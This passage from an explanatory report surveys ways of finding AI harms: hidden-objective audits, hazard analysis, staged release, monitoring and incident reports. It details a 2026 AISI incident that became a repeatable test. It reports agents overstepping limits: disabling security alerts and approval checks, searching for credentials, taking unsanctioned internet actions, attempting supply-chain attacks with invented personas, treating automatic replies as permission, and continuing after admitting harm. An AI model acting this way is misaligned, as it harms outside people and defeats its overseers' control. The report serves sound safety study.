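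Four teams who didn't know the objective investigated the model, and three found it. Those three had the model's internal parameters and its training data. Their methods included looking for concepts in the model's internal activity, questioning the model and searching the data. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, as a customer would, and didn't find the objective.

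The result alone is weak evidence that access made the difference. If access didn't matter and one of the four teams was bound to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with less access. But there is good reason to think access helped, because the training data contained documents describing the mistakes the model had learned to exploit. Anyone commissioning an outside audit should ask whether the auditors will see more than a customer can.

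Real problems may be much harder to find than this one. Training may produce an unwanted tendency that no document describes, and the tendency may have several causes. The teams had good reason to think there was something to find, and the researchers could tell them when they were right. Auditors of an ordinary model don't know whether to keep looking, and they may disagree about whether a strange habit is a problem.

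A planted problem is still useful as a positive control for auditors, just as a model known to be unsafe is for red teams. Developers could make the exercise more realistic by using problems they didn't plant, such as flaws they discovered after release but never publicised.

### Methods outside red-teaming

Other methods can reveal harms that neither a red team nor an auditor would find. The table compares five of them, with rough estimates of how long each takes.

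| Method | What it can reveal | What it may miss | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured hazard analysis | Dangerous combinations of actions, people and timing | Losses nobody thought to list | None, if done during design |
| Staged release | Failures that need real work or long tasks | Harms too rare to affect the first users | Days to months |
| Monitoring of real use | Strange behaviour that leaves a record | Effects away from the product | Minutes to weeks |
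| Incident reports | Harms people notice, and patterns across companies | Harms people don't connect with AI | Weeks to years |
| Long-term user study | Slow changes in people's lives | Outcomes nobody asks about | Months to years |

Structured hazard analysis can begin before there is a model to test. *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), by the engineer Nancy Leveson, describes a method in which analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the actions the system can take. For each action, they ask what happens if the system takes it when it shouldn't, fails to take it when it should, takes it at the wrong time, or continues it for too long or stops too soon. Analysts who applied the method to a US missile defence system were studying a known harm, accidental launch, but Leveson reports that they found many ways it could happen that were not obvious.

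One action the email assistant can take is replying to a relative. Each reply may be fine, but an analyst who asks what happens if the assistant continues for too long could think of a year of promises that the user doesn't remember making. The analyst would still need to have listed damage to the user's relationships, or something similar, as a loss. The method helps people work out how a broad worry could come true, which is usually the hard part of turning it into a test.

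A staged release gives the system to a small group first. Before Anthropic let its staff use Mythos Preview more widely as an agent, it introduced a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour. The most concerning behaviour appeared only later, in monitored internal use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Anthropic was worried about long tasks involving several connected systems, which were hard to test in a short time. A staged release helps only if the developer is willing to stop between stages and the first users resemble later ones, and a company's engineers may use the system differently from teenagers or pensioners.

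Monitoring can reveal situations that no test writer would have thought of. OpenAI found an agent that had switched off security alerts after a user told it not to send Slack messages. The agent had applied the instruction to the monitoring system's alerts too. Nobody was attacking the agent, and the instruction was harmless. A red team could now test many instructions that an agent might apply too broadly, but somebody had to notice this case first.

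Developers can also search old records. When Anthropic reviewed its past cybersecurity tests, it first scanned the transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude read the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Anthropic reports that the search found the four incidents it already knew about. Finding known incidents is a useful check, but a search that catches only 40 per cent of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 40. The scan would also miss harms that didn't involve the internet. Anthropic could ask people to read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts without telling them what to look for.

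Developers can do some of this monitoring before release by running a new model on real past tasks. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra on 54,218 of its own programming tasks and recorded 34 serious flags, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one flagged case, an agent turned off the approval required for each action and then scheduled a task to run by itself. Although the total fell, Astra had more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. A developer looking only at the total would have missed that increase.

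Incident reports can show that a problem isn't limited to one company. The AI Incident Database's *Supply chains* page lists incidents by the kind of system affected, so a reader can find similar cases from different developers. By October 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot AI had all disclosed unwanted behaviour by agents within a few months, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. One company could blame a faulty test environment, but that explanation is less convincing when five have similar problems. The number of reports doesn't show how common a problem is, because some companies search their records harder than others and companies don't have to publish everything they find.

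Long-term studies are the best of the five for finding slow effects on people. The four-week trial of ChatGPT linked heavier use to loneliness, but its questionnaires covered only outcomes the researchers had chosen. Researchers could look for effects they hadn't thought of by adding diaries and open interviews, and by talking to people close to the users. In the invented case of the family quarrels, for example, an aunt would probably have noticed something wrong before her nephew did.

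### From strange internet traffic to a repeatable test

In 2026, AISI took an odd observation through most of the steps needed to turn it into a new test. On 28 July, general security monitoring flagged data leaving one of AISI's test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI was measuring whether agents could break into a simulated network, and had given them internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, says that AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

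AISI stopped the test and reviewed all 122 runs using software and expert readers. In 10 of them, agents had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in a single run. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

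Such an action occurred in 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs and 1 of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs. These rates are poor estimates of how often it would happen again, because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages with instructions for using its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI had also disabled the developers' filters for cyberattacks, and in some runs a mistake in the task instructions made the task appear impossible to complete within its limits.

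The behaviour was only partly new. A week earlier, AISI had reported that every model it tested for cheating, which it defined as acting outside the scope of a task, had tried to cheat. But AISI had not expected agents to go this far, and had never seen one try to manipulate real people in this way. It had also not told the agents how they could use the internet, as OpenAI notes in its account. A reviewer could perhaps have predicted some of this behaviour by asking what an agent might do with the internet besides downloading tools.

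To confirm a failure, researchers need to find out whether it happens again and why. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from a point in the transcript shortly before the attack on the open-source project. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model began the attack in 83 per cent of these replays, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. The 83 per cent applies only once a model has reached that point, so it doesn't conflict with the much lower share of full runs in which the model attacked.

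AISI tested whether the model had mistaken a real person for part of the simulation. AISI edited the model's summary of its work so far to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The Indian Express reports that this didn't reduce the rate of attacks. When researchers asked the model whether continuing would cause harm, it often said yes and then continued. It also tended to conclude, wrongly, that its targets were simulated. A clearer warning was therefore unlikely to be enough.

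Meanwhile, AISI had built a fully simulated test for the same kind of behaviour. The test measured how often models carried out a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on, when the task hadn't asked for one. In the results AISI reported on 28 September, GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The filters against cyberattacks were again off, and AISI warns that the models may have behaved differently because they detected signs of a simulation.

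The July incident almost certainly shaped the September test. In both, agents invented identities, tried to deceive software developers and submitted malicious code to open-source projects. AISI wrote that information from earlier incidents had been valuable for assessing the models. It also wrote that how to spot failures that have not occurred in earlier models is "an urgent and open technical question". The September test measured a known risk, and AISI could build it because its security software had caught the July incident by chance.

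A test based on one incident may be a poor guide to how a model will behave in another. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built an evaluation to see whether models exceed their permitted scope when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI reported that, without the safeguards used in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. Less than a month later, Astra did worse than Sol in AISI's test. Astra may have improved in situations like the first incident without becoming more cautious in general. It may also be able to finish a complicated attack that Sol could not. Developers need tests based on several incidents, and they should vary the details of each.

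After the July incident, AISI decided to tighten its control of internet access, monitor tests while they run, and check that agents can complete each task in the intended way. In the September simulations, it also tried the simpler measure of stating in the instructions that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. This suggests developers should limit what an agent can reach as well as tell it what it may do.

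The next step is to attack the repairs. Testers could give an agent a hard task and try to find situations in which it contacts somebody outside the permitted systems without triggering the new monitor. Any such contact would count as a successful attack, whether through an open-source project, a shop or a telephone service, so a defence against only one kind of target wouldn't pass. AISI already has a team that does similar work on AI companies' internal monitors. The tests should run in a simulation with no route to the internet. Testers should also keep the original scenario as a fixed evaluation, as OpenAI does with old jailbreaks while running new rounds of automated attacks.

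Some of the readers should have only one task, to report what seems odd. In AISI's September test, GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Help Net Security reports that the two older models never asked. A tester could now check whether agents accept approval from other sources with no authority to give it, such as an out-of-office message.
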